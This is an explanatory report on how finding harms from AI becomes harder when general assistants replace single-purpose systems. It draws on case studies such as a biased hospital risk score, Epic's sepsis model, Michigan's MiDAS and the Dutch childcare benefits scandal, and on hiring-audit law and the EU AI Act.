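# How harm detection changes when one general AI model replaces many single-purpose systems

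## What has to be in place before anyone can detect a harm from AI?

Harm detection means finding out that an AI system has damaged someone's health, income, rights or safety, early enough to do something about it. Until recently, most AI systems were single-purpose: algorithms built and deployed for one defined task. A hospital would buy one to predict which patients were about to deteriorate, and a benefits office would run another to score claims for fraud. Since OpenAI launched ChatGPT in 2022, people have increasingly done this kind of work with general-purpose assistants, such as ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and Microsoft's Copilot. Each of these products is built on one broad AI model, and people use it for tasks its maker did not specify.

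An organisation that buys a single-purpose system normally has to decide what the system is for, and much of the process for detecting harm starts from that decision. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) points out that existing standards for managing AI risk mainly address narrow systems. A key early step is to specify the system's intended use, operating conditions and boundaries. An assistant that explains a blood test, rewrites a cover letter and ranks forty job applicants in one afternoon has no intended use in that sense. Its harms may be no worse than those of single-purpose tools, and could well be milder, but anyone looking for them can't start from a defined use in the usual way.

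### Five steps from an event to a response

A harm comes to light in five steps. An event occurs, someone observes it, someone attributes it to a system, someone counts it with similar cases, and someone who can act hears of it. If any later step fails, the harm continues, and to an outsider it looks as if there were no harm.

The event may be an incident, in which the use of an AI system contributed to harm, or a near miss, which could have led to harm but did not. If a chatbot tells a patient the wrong dose and a pharmacist catches the error in time, that is a near miss. It helps a great deal to have a decision point, an identifiable step at which a system's output affects what happens to someone, because an investigator then knows where to look.

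Observation requires someone who is in a position to see the event and has something to compare it with. A patient who takes the wrong dose feels ill, but a job applicant whom a system has unfairly marked down gets the same rejection email as one who was fairly rejected. Attribution is even harder, because the observer has to know that a system was involved. The affected party, meaning the person who bears the consequences of an output whether or not they used the system, often does not know this.

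Measuring how common a harm is requires a definition of which cases count as the same harm, and a denominator. Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, call this denominator exposure, meaning the opportunity for harm to occur. In practice, it is the number of occasions on which the harm could have happened. Twelve wrongful rejections among 300 applicants is a rate of 4%, while twelve among 300,000 is 0.004%, and the two rates call for quite different responses. Mengesha and colleagues write that for most kinds of AI harm, nobody outside the companies has the exposure figure, because the numbers of automated decisions and conversations are not public or do not exist.

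Someone who can act on the harm then has to be told about it. The provider, the company that develops the model and offers access to it, can change the model. The deployer, an organisation that uses the model in its own work or builds a product on it, can change how its staff use the model or stop using it. A regulator can sometimes compel either to act. None of them is likely to have all the evidence. *The Role of Governments in Increasing Interconnected Post-Deployment Monitoring of AI* (Stein, Bernardi and Dunlop, 2024) sorts the evidence by who has it. The firms that host models usually know which sectors and applications use them, and application developers know what people do with their applications. Evidence about effects on people has to come from other sources, such as incident reports or surveys of those affected. The paper argues that somebody must combine this evidence before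 a cause can be linked to an effect.

### One employer, two ways of reading résumés

Suppose an employer receives 2,000 applications in a year, 500 of them from people over 50. Its AI marks down long careers for reasons unrelated to the work, so 10% of the older applicants get an interview, compared with 20% of equally qualified younger ones. With equal treatment, 100 older applicants would have been interviewed instead of 50, but no one can identify the 50 who missed out.

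In the first version of the story, the employer has bought a résumé-scoring tool. The event is a score below the cut-off, which happens at a clear decision point. The applicants notice nothing unusual, but the tool stores a score for every application, so an analyst who knows or can estimate the applicants' ages can compare scores by age. Attribution is fairly simple because there is one product with one cut-off, and the analyst can resubmit the same résumés with the dates altered and see whether the scores change. Counting is also simple because all 2,000 applications went through the same step. By the standard test for a difference between two proportions, a gap of 10% against 20% in a pool that size would arise by chance less than once in a million times. The analyst can then tell the head of recruitment, who can switch the tool off, and the vendor, who can correct it for its other customers.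 Somebody can carry out every step, but the process can still fail if the employer never runs the comparison or the vendor refuses to cooperate, and in several well-known cases outsiders had to force the matter.

In the second version, the employer buys nothing. Ten recruiters handle 200 applications each and paste the résumés into an assistant, each with a different request. One asks for a percentage match with the job description, another for a summary of strengths and weaknesses, and another for the best five. The same 50 people may lose their interviews. But when a summary leaves out a relevant job, the recruiter who reads it rejects the applicant herself and remembers the decision as her own judgement. Nobody has recorded which résumés went through the assistant or what the recruiters asked it to do. If one recruiter kept her own records, she would find that 5 of her 50 older applicants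 and 30 of her 150 younger ones got through. That is the same gap, but in a group this small, luck alone would produce a gap at least as large about one time in ten.

The employer can still add up its final interview lists, whatever tools its staff used, and it would find the full gap there. But it could not tell whether the assistant, the recruiters or the wording of the advertisements had caused the gap. So the chain in this version breaks mainly at attribution, which makes the last step fail too. The head of recruitment may not know that there is anything to switch off, and the provider, which may hold the conversations, does not know who got an interview.

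Recruiters do work like this. For *Resume-ing Control* (2026), Surati, Bellini and Black interviewed 22 recruiting professionals in the United States between September and December 2025. Eighteen said they used ChatGPT, Gemini or Copilot, and several of them also used dedicated recruiting software such as Workday, Greenhouse or HireVue. One said she asked ChatGPT for a percentage match between a résumé and a job description, which she regarded as "a helpful tip". Another relied on her company's internal AI tool for the first screening and saw no need to double-check whom it filtered out. A third put AI-written interview summaries into the file for the hiring manager, and people very rarely went back to the full transcripts.

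Most of the interviewees nonetheless felt that they alone controlled the decisions. One director of recruitment insisted that AI made no real decisions in his hiring, although his team used Gemini to organise its conversations with hiring managers and used AI to turn those conversations into interview questions and scoring rubrics. A recruiter who sincerely thinks no AI decision took place will not record one, which can hide benefits as well as harms. For example, one chief executive hired a woman she had been inclined to pass over, partly because ChatGPT had shortlisted her. Surati and colleagues chose people who already used generative AI, so their interviews are good evidence of how the practice works but can't show how common it is.

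### How far assistants have replaced dedicated tools

The best figures are on health information. *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health* (Kikuchi, Pasquini and Yam, 2026) reports a survey of 3,488 US adults, conducted for the Pew Research Center in June 2026. About 34% used chatbots for at least one health purpose. A quarter of all adults used them to work out the cause of symptoms, 20% to understand lab results and 15% to help decide whether to see a doctor. A purpose-built symptom checker or a nurse's telephone line might once have handled that last question.

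The use of chatbots for health information has grown quickly, mostly through general products. Rock Health's *The tortoise and the hare of care* reports that 32% of 8,000 US adults surveyed in December 2025 had ever used a chatbot for health information, double the share a year earlier. Of all respondents, 23% had used ChatGPT, while only 5% had used a chatbot from their healthcare provider and 4% one from their insurer. Rock Health invests in digital health and has an interest in the trend, but the health policy organisation KFF also found rapid growth, with monthly use rising from 17% of Americans in 2024 to 29%, as Good Morning America reported.

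OpenAI's *AI as a Healthcare Ally* (2026) reports that more than 5% of all ChatGPT messages worldwide concern healthcare and that over 40 million people send one every day. Rutgers University's *State of the Prompt*, which draws on 3.4 million ChatGPT conversations that volunteers in the United States shared with researchers, reports that one conversation in ten is about health. The two shares are compatible because the first counts messages worldwide, while the second counts whole conversations among the American volunteers.

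The evidence for hiring is weaker, because most of it comes from companies that sell résumé services and because "AI" in their surveys can mean anything from a dedicated ranking product to a pasted prompt. Bramwell's *8 in 10 Hiring Managers Say They Use AI* reports a poll of 1,000 US hiring managers, in which 79% said their companies used AI somewhere in recruitment and 35% said they used it to screen or rank applications. A survey of 1,342 managers about their existing staff gives better evidence of which tools managers choose. Roughly 60% said they relied on AI for decisions about the people who report to them, including raises and dismissals, according to Law and the Workplace's *Survey of Managers Highlights the Widespread Use and Potential Risks* (2025). Resume Builder's *Half of Managers Use AI to Determine Who Gets Promoted and Fired* reports that, among the managers who used AI,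 53% relied most on ChatGPT, 29% on Copilot and 16% on Gemini, which leaves almost nothing for specialised products. The exact percentages may be unreliable, but the lead over specialised products is so large that it is probably real even if the sample was poor.

The evidence on public administration is mostly anecdotal. SHRM's *How Fire Department's HR Leader Used AI to Rebuild Recruiting* describes a county official who began drafting job descriptions and interview materials with Copilot because it was already on her computer. Her department had not bought a recruiting system, and there was no formal rollout or committee. The stakes were modest, but without a purchase or a committee, the department lacked two of the occasions on which an agency would write down what a tool is for.

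General assistants have only partly replaced single-purpose systems. Fierce Healthcare's *US adults still turn to providers for accurate health information* reported that, in an October 2025 Pew survey, 85% of US adults got health information from healthcare providers at least sometimes, 60% from major health websites and 22% from chatbots. The recruiters who use ChatGPT still use Workday as well. AI providers have also begun to turn their assistants back into products with a stated purpose. OpenAI announced a separate health mode in *Introducing ChatGPT Health* (2026) and opened it to US adults that July. A named health product restores some of what investigators lose when a general assistant replaces single-purpose systems.

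Much assistant use also replaced no algorithm. In the OpenAI data described in *Writing drops from 34% to 21% of ChatGPT requests since July 2024* (Rijo, 2026), practical advice made up 28.1% of ChatGPT requests and writing another 21%. Before 2022, someone who wanted advice on a quarrel with a sister would have asked a friend, searched the web or done nothing. There is no earlier system's error rate to compare against, and many of these conversations have no decision point either.

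### Four ways a harm can appear

Whether the five steps work depends heavily on the form a harm takes. The easiest harm to detect is a discrete event, which has a date and usually a witness. In Rock Health's survey, 18% of the people who used chatbots for health said they had adjusted a medication afterwards. If one of those changes goes wrong, a doctor may well see the result, but tracing it to the chatbot depends on whether the patient mentions the chatbot.

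The age gap among the job applicants is a statistical disparity, so no single rejection can reveal it. Someone has to count the outcomes for each age group and compare them before anyone can observe the gap.

A gradual change in a person is hard to detect because it doesn't happen at any one moment. Surati and colleagues found signs that recruiters, especially junior ones, were losing the ability to evaluate candidates for themselves, although no single use of the assistant caused this. More serious cases follow the same pattern. Mengesha and colleagues cite news reports of people, often teenagers, who died by suicide after confiding in chatbots, in many cases over thousands of messages. A reviewer who reads any one of those messages may find nothing alarming, and the person who is changing is in a poor position to notice.

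Harm can also fall on someone outside the conversation. The rejected applicant is one example, so this category overlaps with the others. Another is a patient whose daughter asks the questions, which is common. In October 2026, US users sent ChatGPT more than 40 million messages a week about healthcare for someone else, according to an OpenAI estimate reported in EconoTimes' *OpenAI brings free ChatGPT workshops to caregivers in five US cities*. Unless they share what they know, neither the user who saw the answer nor the patient who lives with the result has enough information to file a complaint.

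Public records of AI harm are therefore skewed. Mengesha and colleagues write that the databases that collect incidents from news reports contain too many sudden, dramatic events and too few slow or diffuse ones. For example, newspapers may report a poisoning that followed bad advice, but they probably won't report that fifty people over 50 each missed out on an interview.

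## How were harms found in systems built for one decision?

Some of the best-documented algorithmic harms come from systems that hospitals and public agencies used for a single kind of decision. Four cases, three American and one Dutch, illustrate how people found such harms, what records they relied on and how long it took.

### Two algorithms in hospitals

Many American health systems run care management programmes, which give patients with complex illnesses extra help, such as dedicated nurses. The programmes are expensive, so health systems use algorithms to choose the patients who seem likely to need the most care. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues examined one of the most widely used in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (2019). By industry estimates, such algorithms score about 200 million people in the United States each year.

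The researchers worked with a large academic hospital and obtained the scores of 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients for 2013 to 2015. A score above the 97th percentile automatically marked a patient for the programme, and one above the 55th prompted the patient's doctor to consider it. The researchers could also link each score to the data used to calculate it and to the patient's later outcomes, including diagnoses, laboratory results and insurance claims.

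Obermeyer and colleagues then compared Black and White patients who had the same score. At the 97th percentile, Black patients had 4.8 active chronic conditions on average, about 26% more than the 3.8 among White patients. This gap arose because the developers had trained the algorithm to predict the cost of care. Black patients have less access to care, so health systems spend less on them than on equally ill White patients. If two people have equally severe diabetes and one sees a doctor half as often, her care costs less and she gets a lower score. The researchers calculated that removing the disparity would raise the Black share of patients selected for extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%.

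The developer could easily have missed this, because the algorithm predicted costs fairly well. The bias showed up only when someone compared the scores with how sick patients were. The researchers took their findings to the manufacturer, which confirmed them on a national data set of more than 3.5 million patients, as Chicago Booth reports. Together they tested a version that predicted health as well as cost. That version reduced the bias by 84% according to Healthcare Dive, or 86% according to Chicago Booth. When the paper appeared in October 2019, its newest data was almost four years old.

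The other hospital case concerns sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* cites research that associates each hour of delay in treatment with a 4% increase in mortality. Epic, which sells electronic health record software, offered its customers a model that warned staff which patients might be developing sepsis, and hundreds of US hospitals adopted it.

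Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021), in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients*, tested Epic's sepsis model on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan between December 2018 and October 2019. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 of them. The usual measure of such a model is the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis gets a higher score than one without it. Random guessing would give 0.5. Epic had reported an AUC between 0.76 and 0.83, but Wong and colleagues found 0.63. At the alert threshold they studied, the model would have raised an alert in 18% of all stays, or roughly 6,900. Only about one in eight of those patients had sepsis, and the model missed 67% of all patients with sepsis.

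That finding is about accuracy and doesn't show how many patients were harmed. Doctors and nurses were watching the same patients and caught many cases without the model. The model's accuracy also varied by hospital. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports AUCs from 0.47 to 0.83 in external tests, which range from worse than chance to good.

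Epic released a second version in November 2022, seventeen months after the Michigan paper. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* tested it on 227,091 hospital stays in four health systems and found AUCs between 0.82 and 0.92. But most alerts were still false, and the study recommended that each hospital check the model on its own patients.

### Two systems for catching benefit fraud

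Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency introduced MiDAS, the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System, in October 2013. The software compared claimants' reports with employers' wage records and treated a mismatch as possible fraud. A federal appeals court described the process in *Cahoo v. SAS Analytics* (2019). One method was to spread a worker's earnings evenly over a quarter. Suppose a woman earned $6,500 in the first five weeks of a thirteen-week quarter, lost her job and truthfully claimed benefits for the other eight. Averaging gives her $500 in every week, so she appears to have hidden income in all eight weeks she claimed.

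The agency then sent the claimant a questionnaire, often to an online account that she no longer checked. If she did not reply within ten days, the software could find her guilty of fraud by default. She then had to repay the benefits and pay a penalty of up to four times their value. The state could take the money from her wages or tax refunds.

The claimants noticed first, sometimes only when money went missing. Their lawyers saw the same pattern in file after file, and in April 2015 a group of claimants and the United Auto Workers union sued in federal court. The agency stopped the automatic findings that August. It still had a file for each finding, so it could check them. Its review, completed in 2017, concluded that 85% of the 40,195 findings the software had made alone were wrong, as were 44% of another 22,589 in which staff had played some part. (The 93% figure often given in accounts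 of the case comes from an earlier review of 22,427 findings.) The agency had wrongly accused people about 44,000 times in less than two years. It refunded about $21 million, and in 2022 the state agreed to pay another $20 million to settle a second lawsuit.

In the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, the tax authority paid parents a benefit in advance and reclaimed it from those who turned out not to qualify. From 2013 it used a risk model to select applications for manual checks, and until 2018 the model took account of whether the applicant was a Dutch national. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) reports that the officials who made the checks were not told why an application had scored as high risk. But most of the damage came from how the authority reclaimed the money. If parents lacked documents for even a small part of their childcare costs, it often demanded the whole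 year's benefit back, and some families owed tens of thousands of euros.

In 2014 the authority stopped the benefits of several hundred parents who used the same childminding agency in Eindhoven. A lawyer, Eva González Pérez, took up their cases. The National Ombudsman investigated and, in August 2017, criticised the authority's treatment of 232 families. In March of that year, Sandra Palmen, a lawyer inside the authority, had written a memo advising that it had acted wrongly and should compensate the parents. Her superiors did not follow the advice, and the public learned of the memo only in 2020.

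Reporters at the newspaper *Trouw* and the broadcaster RTL Nieuws pursued the story through 2018 and 2019. In December 2020 a parliamentary inquiry published *Ongekend onrecht* ("Unprecedented injustice"), which concluded that the state had violated basic principles of the rule of law. The government resigned the next month, and the state has since recognised more than 40,000 parents as victims.

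The model itself came under scrutiny late. The Dutch data protection authority reported in July 2020 that the model's use of nationality was unlawful and discriminatory. Parents had known for years that the tax authority was treating them unjustly, but they could not tell whether a model had picked them out. In the Eindhoven case, a team of fraud investigators had picked them out.

### What the investigators had to work with

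The systems in these cases had little technology in common, and MiDAS was hardly artificial intelligence. But investigators had the same five things to work with in each case, as the table shows.

| Case | Named deployer | Logged decision | Identifiable population | Outcome data | Standard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Health-risk algorithm | Hospital system | Annual risk score | Enrolled primary care patients | Diagnoses, test results, costs | Equal scores should mean equal illness |
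| Epic sepsis model | Hospital | Score during each stay | Hospital inpatients | Diagnoses and treatment times | Clinical definition of sepsis |
| MiDAS | State unemployment agency | Finding of fraud | Benefit claimants | Reopened case files | Legal definition of fraud |
| Dutch childcare benefits | National tax authority | Benefit stopped or reclaimed | Parents receiving the benefit | Complaints, appeals, case files | Benefit, privacy and equality law |

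The deployer mattered because people could complain to it or sue it. The logged decisions and the identifiable population together provided the exposure figure needed to calculate a rate. Without the 62,784 findings in its files, Michigan would have had complaints but no way to calculate an error rate.

Outcome data was easier to get in the hospitals than in the benefit agencies. Hospitals record diagnoses as part of treating people, so Obermeyer and colleagues could use existing records. A false finding of fraud creates no such record. When an innocent claimant gives up and pays, the agency's accounts show money recovered from a fraudster, and the system appears to work. Someone had to reopen the files to find the error, and the agencies had little reason to do so until outsiders forced them.

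The harms people could find also depended on the standard they used. In the health-risk case, the scores looked reasonable when judged against cost but badly biased when judged against illness. Courts have used standards like these to exclude evidence. Forensic laboratories use software to estimate how strongly a DNA mixture points to a suspect, and each laboratory must first test which kinds of sample the software can handle. *Compliant But Unsatisfactory* (Jin, Asemota and colleagues, 2026) describes federal cases in which judges excluded the software's results because the sample fell outside the range the laboratory had tested. The judges could do this because someone had written down beforehand what the software was for.

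### The four-fifths rule

The usual standard in American hiring compares each group's selection rate with that of the group selected at the highest rate. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the federal agency that enforces employment discrimination law, treats a rate below 80% of the highest as a warning sign. Kusner and Loftus (2020) explain the rule in an article reprinted in Stoyanovich and Wood's *Introduction and Algorithmic Fairness (Part 2)*.

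Suppose an employer selects 60 of 100 applicants from one group and 40 of 100 from another. The ratio of the selection rates is 0.40 / 0.60, or about 0.67, which is below the threshold of 0.8, so the result needs an explanation. The employer would have had to select at least 48 applicants from the second group to reach the threshold. Falling below it doesn't prove discrimination, because the employer may be able to show that the selection test measures something the job requires.

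The rule is attractive because anyone with four numbers can apply it, but it doesn't account for how many people are involved. If the employer had selected 6 of 10 applicants from one group and 4 of 10 from the other, the ratio would still be 0.67, but luck alone would produce a gap at least that large about half the time. With 100 applicants in each group, selected at the same rates, luck would do so less than one time in a hundred. A large employer can also pass the test while disadvantaging many people. If it selects 25,000 of 50,000 applicants from one group and 21,000 of 50,000 from another, the ratio is 0.84, but the second group has 4,000 fewer successful applicants than it would have had at the first group's rate.

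The rule also works poorly for systems that look for wrongdoing. Suppose a benefits agency accuses 2% of one group of fraud and 4% of another. If an auditor compares the shares of people not accused, 98% and 96%, the ratio is 0.98, which passes easily even though members of the second group are twice as likely to be accused. The ratio is useful only if the auditor chooses the right outcome to compare.

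### Late discoveries, mostly by outsiders

Single-purpose systems were not well supervised, despite the five conditions. In Michigan, the automatic findings ended 22 months after MiDAS launched, and that was the fastest of the four cases. The Dutch families lost their benefits six years before the parliamentary inquiry reported. Hospitals were using Epic's model before Wong and colleagues published their results, and *Multicenter Prospective Validation* states that health systems commonly adopt such tools without testing them on their own patients.

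Most of the people who raised the alarm were outside the organisation that ran the system, or at least outside the team that had chosen it. They were university researchers in the two hospital cases, and claimants and their lawyers in the other two. The Dutch tax authority received an accurate internal warning in 2017 but did not act on it. The records were necessary for detection, but having them did not ensure that anyone would examine them.

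Many similar harms may also have gone undetected. The famous cases are the ones that came to light, so we can't use them to estimate what share of harmful systems people caught. Outside researchers tend to study systems they can access. Bandy (2021), in *Problematic Machine Behavior*, reviewed 62 audits of public-facing algorithms, and 45 of them concerned search, advertising or recommendation systems, which a researcher can often test from an ordinary computer. A benefits agency's fraud model is much harder to test that way. Obermeyer and colleagues describe their access to an algorithm's inputs, outputs and outcomes as rare.

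Researchers without access to the records they need can sometimes create their own. Mökander (2023), in *Auditing of AI*, describes a 2004 experiment in which Bertrand and Mullainathan sent employers fictitious résumés that were similar except for the applicant's name. Résumés with White-sounding names were 50% more likely to get a callback than those with Black-sounding names. The method works on people or software, as long as there is a fixed place to send the application and a definite answer comes back.

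Finding a problem did not always lead to a remedy. Birhane, Steed and colleagues (2024), in *AI auditing*, collected 341 academic audit studies from 2018 to 2022 and examined audits by journalists, regulators, law firms and others. They found that only some audits led to consequences such as a redesign, a recall or a change in policy. Auditors not under contract with the company usually struggled to get the information they needed, and some risked retaliation when they published.

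### Duties to audit and report

Governments have tried to make detection depend less on luck by imposing legal duties. New York City's Local Law 144, which the city began enforcing in July 2023, is the best-studied example in hiring. An employer that uses an automated tool to screen candidates must obtain an independent bias audit every year, publish a summary and notify the candidates. The audit must report selection rates by sex and by race or ethnicity, along with the ratios between them, as in the four-fifths rule. The law sets no minimum ratio and does not require the auditor to examine age or disability.

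*Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024) reports that 155 student investigators checked the websites of 391 employers and found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. The other employers didn't necessarily break the law. Some probably used no such tool, and the law covers only tools that substantially assist or replace human discretion. Employers judge for themselves whether their tools meet that description. Jin and colleagues point out that a company can decide a tool is out of scope even if it is biased and affects who gets hired. An outsider who finds no report on a company's website can't tell whether the company ignored the law or wasn't required to publish one.

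The city found few violations. Penalties can reach $1,500 a day for each violation (Mills, 2026, *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims*), but the state comptroller reported in December 2025 that the responsible department had received only two complaints in two years. The department had reviewed 32 companies and identified one case of non-compliance, while the comptroller's auditors found at least 17 potential cases among the same companies. So few complaints in a city with millions of workers is roughly what one would expect if rejected applicants don't know that a tool was involved.

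An audit can comply with the rules and still be weak. Jin and colleagues studied five audits of forensic DNA software, all of which could be read as complying with the relevant national standard. The standard was meant to make laboratories restrict the use of the software where testing showed failures, but the audits avoided calling errors failures and set no such restrictions. Part of the problem was the standard's wording, which called for laboratories to "address" or "consider" certain matters without specifying how much testing this required.

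Medical devices have had reporting duties for much longer. In the United States, manufacturers must report deaths, serious injuries and certain malfunctions to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which publishes the reports in a database called MAUDE. *Artificial intelligence related safety issues associated with FDA medical device reports* (Handley, Krevat and colleagues, 2024) covers 429 reports about devices that used AI. In 108 of them, or 25%, the AI might have contributed to the problem. Another 148, or 34%, contained too little information to tell, even though the devices were named products whose manufacturers had a legal duty to report.

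In *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices*, Babic, Cohen and colleagues (2025) examined reports on about 950 AI devices and judged the reporting system inadequate for assessing their safety. One of their objections is that the system was developed around equipment that breaks. A model can become less accurate because the hospital's patients have changed, without malfunctioning in any obvious way, and no single patient's record would reveal the decline. The health-risk algorithm would have been just as hard to report, since it was working as its developers designed it.

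### Where *Mobley v. Workday* stands

The largest current American court case over a hiring algorithm has advanced while some of the five conditions remain in dispute. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with a disability, says that from 2018 he applied for 80 to 100 jobs with employers that used Workday's recruiting software and got none of them. Mealey's *Judge Certifies Collective Action In Workday AI Hiring Suit* (2025) reports that he complained to the EEOC in June 2021, that the agency dismissed his complaint in November 2022, and that he sued Workday in February 2023. He suspected software was involved partly because some rejections came within hours, according to Columbus' BIN 1230's *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action* (2026).

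Workday maintains that its customers make the hiring decisions, so the parties have disputed which organisation is responsible. Akin Gump's *Court Allows Discrimination Claims Against AI Hiring Tool to Proceed* (2026) explains that the court rejected the argument that Workday was an employment agency but accepted that it could be the employers' agent, because they had plausibly given it part of the work of rejecting and advancing candidates. In May 2025 the court provisionally allowed applicants aged 40 and over to join the age claim as a group, though Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* (2025) notes that the standard at that stage was lenient. More than 15,000 people have since joined.

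According to Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*, the judge ruled in June 2026 that attorney-client privilege protected Workday's bias-testing data, so the company did not have to give it to the applicants. Three weeks later she let claims under California law proceed. Insurance Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026) reports that she also allowed a claim that the software can screen out disabled people through indirect signs such as gaps in employment. The privilege ruling matters for detection generally because tests for bias may exist and still be unavailable to the people the bias would affect.

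In September the plaintiffs asked the court to certify a wider class action covering race, sex, age and disability. Workday opposed this on 10 November and also asked the judge to break up the existing age-discrimination group. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) summarises the filings. The company argues that for most of the 15,000 there is no evidence that its AI features scored or screened them, because each employer chooses whether to switch the features on. It also points out that the plaintiffs' expert did not analyse age, because the data that Workday and others had produced contained no ages. The judge will hear both motions on 9 March 2027, and no court has yet decided whether the software discriminated against anyone.

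Workday also argues that applicants reported the same experience, rejection or silence, from the 112 employers that had enabled one of the disputed features and from nearly 500 that had not. This supports the company's point that an applicant can't tell from a rejection whether AI was involved. It is poor evidence that the features had no effect, because nearly everyone who joins a lawsuit about rejection has been rejected. To test for an effect, an analyst would need to compare the selection rates of older and younger applicants at both sets of employers. The plaintiffs say Workday's system handled more than 356 million applications in 2024, so there would be enough cases, but the analyst would still need the applicants' ages.

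## Which of these conditions are missing when people use a general assistant?

An investigator has far less to work with in the case of the ten recruiters who paste résumés into an assistant than with MiDAS or Epic's sepsis model. The investigator can still identify the recruiters' employer, but nobody there has declared what the assistant is for, which weakens most of the other conditions.

### A purpose that the user chooses

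The European Union's AI Act places its strictest duties on "high-risk" systems. The European Commission explains that a system can fall into this category through its use in one of the sensitive areas listed in Annex III of the Act, which include filtering job applications and evaluating candidates. The provider of a high-risk system will have to test it, document it and build in logging. A deployer that uses such an Annex III system to help make decisions about people will have to tell them it is being used. These duties would give an investigator several of the things they need.

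Whether they apply usually depends on the system's intended purpose, according to Jones Day's *Draft EU Guidelines Clarify When AI Systems Are High-Risk* (2026). The law firm Cuatrecasas adds that the provider sets this purpose in its instructions for use, technical documentation and promotional material. The vendor of a résumé-scoring tool can hardly avoid mentioning recruitment there, but the maker of a general assistant may never mention it.

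There are two ways to read the Act in that case. DLA Piper (2026) argues that users define the intended purpose of a tool like Copilot or ChatGPT by deciding what to do with it. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) put more responsibility on the provider. According to SRD Rechtsanwälte's *High-Risk AI under the EU AI Act*, they classify a general-purpose system as high-risk if the provider's own materials do not consistently exclude high-risk uses. In *Classification of high risk AI systems*, PLMJ notes that the guidelines are not legally binding but expects supervisory authorities to take them into account.

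A provider can therefore avoid the high-risk duties by ruling out uses such as hiring. Under Article 25 of the Act, a customer or other organisation takes on a provider's legal duties if it changes a system's intended purpose so that the system becomes high-risk. This expressly includes general-purpose systems. The original provider must normally supply documentation and technical help, but not if it clearly specified that its system must not be turned into a high-risk one.

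If one of the ten recruiters used an assistant to rank forty applicants, and the assistant's terms forbid that use, her employer could become responsible for testing and documenting a model that it did not build and can't inspect. This responsibility would result from a prompt that the head of recruitment has never seen. Article 25 makes it fairly clear who is responsible once the purpose has changed, but it doesn't provide a way to detect the change.

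Making the final choice herself would not exempt the recruiter from the rules. The law firm Arthur Cox explains that, under the draft guidelines, human involvement does not affect whether a system is high-risk. Some systems on the list can be exempt, but SRD Rechtsanwälte notes that the exemption excludes any that profile people, which ranking applicants probably does. By contrast, whether New York City's law applies depends on how much the tool contributes to the decision.

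### How governments list an assistant

Public registers of AI depend on declared uses too. Most US federal agencies must publish an annual inventory of their AI "use cases". The Office of Management and Budget's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025) defines a use case as a specific scenario in which AI helps an agency do its work. According to the guidance, agencies can't practicably report every instance of commercial AI separately, so they may report 20 common uses collectively, including writing first drafts, summarising long reports and prioritising incoming emails. They must still report any "high-impact" use individually.

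The collective entries in the US International Trade Commission's *2025 Inventory of AI Use Cases* (2026) list Microsoft 365 Copilot against nine generic tasks, with "1-100" users for each. The commission investigates whether imports are injuring American industries, and an outsider can't tell from these entries whether its staff use Copilot to summarise press cuttings or the evidence in a trade case. The National Archives' *Inventory of NARA Artificial Intelligence (AI) Use Cases* has a single workplace-productivity entry for Google's Gemini across email, documents and other office software. The Department of Energy's *DOE AI Use Case Inventory* comes with a separate list of estimated licence numbers for each category of use. Licence counts give some idea of how many people could use a tool, but they don't measure exposure, because one employee may never open the assistant while another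 may consult it on every case.

The government-wide totals are hard to interpret for the same reason. *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB* (FedScoop) reports about 3,600 use cases, and GovExec (2026) counts 102 that run on Copilot and 25 on Anthropic's Claude. Yet a White House official told a conference that more than three quarters of the largest agencies had each given a major chatbot to at least 10,000 employees. The totals also depend on how agencies report. NASA went from 18 entries to 425 in a year, and its spokeswoman attributed the increase to more comprehensive reporting, not to a major change in use. The Defense Department does not have to file an inventory, although *Pentagon officials boast of using AI to generate Congress reports* (Hale, 2026) reports that 1.5 million of its workers use its GenAI.mil platform.

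The individual entries for high-impact uses, about 12% of the inventory, should be the most useful to an investigator. A use counts as high-impact if the AI is a principal basis for a decision or action. Agencies decided that another 110 uses were not high-impact, though they would normally have presumed they were. Valerie Wirtschafter, who analysed the inventory for the Brookings Institution, told FedScoop that many agencies justified this by saying the AI was not the principal basis for a decision. She considers that definition extremely narrow. Sorelle Friedler, a computer scientist who worked on the previous administration's AI policy, would ask whether the AI is part of the decision at all, which is easier to determine.

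Her version would probably catch more of the uses that matter here. Officials may feel that they alone control their decisions, as most of the recruiters in Surati and colleagues' interviews did. They could then honestly report that an assistant was not the principal basis for any decision, even if it wrote the only summary they read.

### Conversations that nobody has to keep

A résumé-scoring tool stores a score for each applicant. An assistant may store a conversation about forty applicants, but the conversation doesn't show which of them the recruiter rejected. An investigator would have to find the conversations about hiring, match each answer to an applicant, and work out whether the recruiter followed it.

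Often, nobody has to keep the conversation either. The National Archives' *Guidance on Applying the Federal Records Act to Artificial Intelligence Materials* of August 2026 tells federal agencies that using an AI platform does not in itself create a federal record. An agency does not necessarily have to preserve material in ChatGPT or Claude unless someone captures it in an agency system and uses it for official purposes. The material is more likely to be a record if staff circulate it or rely on it in a decision. The guidance affects many people. Will (2026), in *Agencies can use some AI without creating records, memo says*, reports that the government's discounted deals with AI companies had more than 3.4 million users in May.

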